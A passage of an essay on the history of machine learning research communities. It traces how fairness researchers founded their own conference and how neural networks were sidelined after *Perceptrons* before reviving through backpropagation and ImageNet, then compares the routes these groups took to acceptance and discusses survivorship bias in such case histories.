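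It is harder to say who had been excluded. Machine learning conferences did not ban fairness papers, and they hosted the workshop. But a workshop paper carries less weight than a conference paper, and reviewers who looked for algorithms and experiments were poorly suited to judging work by lawyers, sociologists and philosophers. The founders may have left because the existing conferences undervalued their work, or because they wanted to meet people who would never attend a machine learning conference. The sequence of events fits both explanations. They did not need NeurIPS's permission, and ACM's backing gave them a recognised publisher.

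They gained control over who reviewed the papers and by what criteria. They could publish a legal analysis alongside an algorithm without having to present one as the other. The drawback was that analysts who classify papers by venue, as *Whose Safety?* does, began to count these researchers' work as something other than machine learning. A new algorithm for fair lending could therefore count as machine learning if its author publishes it at ICML, but as ethics if it appears at FAccT.

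But the separation was only partial, since ICML still lists fairness among its topics. Researchers can submit a fairness algorithm to either conference, but they have much less choice with a sociological critique of lending. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own group, but their network analysis cannot show whether separate conferences caused that divide or resulted from it.

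### How neural networks lost their standing

Neural networks were excluded for much longer. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The US Navy funded it, and newspapers promised far more than it could do. A rival group wanted to program computers with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes one of the group's leaders, John McCarthy, as saying he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape the association with cybernetics, the older field from which neural networks came. Like Olah, he chose a name that separated his work from what others were already doing.

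The best-known ground for excluding neural networks came from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. It analysed the limits of a simple version of Rosenblatt's machine with a single layer of adjustable connections. One example is the "exclusive or" function, which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1) and w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths. To compute the function, it would have to meet four conditions:

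- Neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on: w₁ > t
- Only the second on: w₂ > t
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of connection strengths will work.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and a third can output 1 if the first is active and the second is not. But there was no generally accepted way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert judged such networks unpromising but had not proved it. In a 1970 review described in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that no enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine a typical perceptron. Most AI researchers nevertheless took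 Minsky and Papert's book as showing that the whole approach was hopeless.

Two of the main groups working on neural networks had given up before the publication of the book popularly blamed for destroying the field, so the popular story is also wrong about the timing. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger grants. The naval office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt's work was closer to traditional science and did not promise large practical benefits. From about 1965, American science funding grew more slowly and agencies wanted more applications. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group of symbolic researchers at three universities received 75% of ARPA and Air Force funding for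 AI research between 1964 and 1974.

Funders therefore had at least as much influence as the critics. The book probably made the decline harder to reverse, and Rosenblatt died in 1971, two years after it came out. In 1976 two leaders of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the main alternative had lost most of its funding.

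Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official reading of *Perceptrons* resulted from symbolic AI's establishment as a field and its need for legitimacy. He notes that people rewrote this history after neural networks revived. His account of how a limited proof became a general verdict on neural networks is convincing. In his thesis, he goes further and claims that technical superiority cannot explain how a controversy ends, because the two sides are disputing which approach is technically superior. This seems too strong. The proof was correct, and training several layers was an unsolved problem, so a funder in 1969 could have had sound technical reasons for doubt.

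### How neural networks came back, twice

Paul Werbos developed a way to train multilayer networks in the 1970s, but met resistance when he proposed using it for neural networks. A group of psychologists, physicists and computer scientists had more success in 1986 with a similar method, backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each connection. The group called its approach "parallel distributed processing", partly to avoid the bad reputation of the older name, connectionism. Olazaran concludes that reopening the dispute took about twenty years and many allies, including physicists, funding agencies and people with faster computers.

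This success did not last. Cardon and colleagues report that from 1995 to 2007 institutional support was rare and conferences rejected papers on neural networks. This time the opponents were other machine learning researchers, who preferred support-vector machines, which worked very well on small datasets. They objected that neural networks are not "convex". Training a support-vector machine is mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution for the chosen objective, whereas training a neural network may produce a worse one. The objection was true, but it did not mean that the networks would perform badly in practice.

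The few researchers who continued, led by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, relied on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). When NeurIPS rejected their papers in 2007, they organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

Cardon and colleagues also counted citations to work on each approach, and found that neural networks had overtaken symbolic AI by the mid-1990s, just as the worst period for neural networks was supposedly beginning. Neural networks could still have been unfashionable among the specialists who decided whether they counted as progress. The rejections came from machine learning and vision conferences, whereas the citation data covers papers from all the sciences, including those by engineers who used neural networks as a tool. The data also compares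 neural networks with symbolic AI, not with support-vector machines.

Neural networks won over computer vision researchers in October 2012, when Hinton's team came first in a competition to classify images from ImageNet. The team's paper gives its error rate as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A vision researcher who described the event to Cardon and colleagues remembered a similar gap but different scores, with 17% for Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky and about 27% for all the leading rivals. No committee had to decide the matter, because the losing researchers had been using the same test for years and could not easily dismiss the result.

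### Comparing the routes

These communities gained their standing in different ways, and most used more than one:

| Community | New track | Separate venue | Outside money | Results rivals could not ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability in language processing | Yes, in 2020 | A workshop from 2018 | No clear role | No clear role |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | Forums, then workshops | Yes | Some |
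| Fairness | No | Its own conference from 2018 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neural networks | No | An offshoot meeting in 2007 | Yes, for survival | Yes, in 2012 |

A new track is the fastest way to get ordinary conference papers, because it comes with reviewers and a place in the programme. But it helps only people who want to submit. ACL's interpretability track existed throughout the years when mechanistic researchers were posting on forums, and few of them used it. The subject was already popular when ACL created the track, so the track may have reflected that popularity more than it caused it. The NeurIPS track for benchmarks is better evidence that a track can change what people publish, because benchmark papers were rare when it began.

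A community can set up its own venue without persuading anyone else, but doing so may leave the dispute unresolved. The Vancouver meeting kept neural network researchers in touch, but their opponents could ignore it, and the ImageNet result was still five years away. FAccT gave fairness researchers a place to publish full conference papers without settling whether those papers are machine learning. That may not matter to people who mainly want good reviewers and useful colleagues. It matters more to a doctoral student who wants a job in a machine learning department.

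Outside money can keep a group going while other researchers doubt it. CIFAR supported Hinton and his colleagues through years of rejection, and without that support the 2012 result might have come later or from other people. But the money did not persuade their critics. Symbolic AI had most of the American funding for a decade and still lost its dominance when its systems disappointed. Denicoff warned against assuming that a larger grant would have rescued Rosenblatt, because he had often heard researchers claim that one more year and another million dollars would have been enough.

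The effect of money is hardest to judge in mechanistic interpretability, because grants, students and interesting results arrived at the same time. Donors may have made the field popular, or they may have funded it because able people already wanted to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the alignment community might lose interest and that some of the resources could disappear. Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in 2025, but ICML hosted the mechanistic interpretability workshop again in 2026. If the field remains part of machine learning after a large fall in funding, that would be good evidence that it no longer depends on its donors.

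A striking result seems to settle a dispute only when both sides already accept the test. Backpropagation impressed many people in 1986, but a decade later machine learning researchers could still prefer a method with better guarantees. ImageNet was different because the vision community had adopted it before the neural network researchers won. Their result also depended on hardware and data they had not created. Graphics processors could train some networks up to 70 times faster, and ImageNet eventually grew to 14 million labelled pictures, compared with the 9,298 used in LeCun's early work on postcodes.

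ImageNet was evaluation work that set the standard for good machine learning. Interpretability researchers have no test with that authority. Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about what to measure, so a circuit that impresses one might not impress the other.

### What case histories leave out

All four communities survived long enough to be written about, which makes their methods look more effective than they may have been. Suppose 40 neglected communities each start a workshop, and five of them become established. A historian who studies only those five will find that every one had a workshop and may conclude that the workshops helped, even though the 35 that disappeared had workshops too. Some groups, such as phrenologists, are never accepted, but phrenology is an unusual example because its central claims were wrong. A group with sound ideas that ran out of money would be much harder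 to find.

Many of these accounts also come from participants or rely on their memories. Cardon and colleagues use three anonymous interviews with French researchers who helped to revive neural networks and had reason to enjoy telling the story of their opponents' defeat. Olazaran interviewed more than 40 people, including Minsky and Papert, but mostly in 1989, about twenty years after the book and long after Rosenblatt had died. Papert admits in an essay on Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* page that he is not a neutral observer of connectionism, whose standard history gives him a part in what he calls a romantic story.

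A better study would pick its communities before anyone knew how they would fare. It could start with the 247 workshop proposals for ICML 2026. If the chairs shared the 203 they rejected, a historian could follow all the groups for ten years and see which of them needed the workshop.
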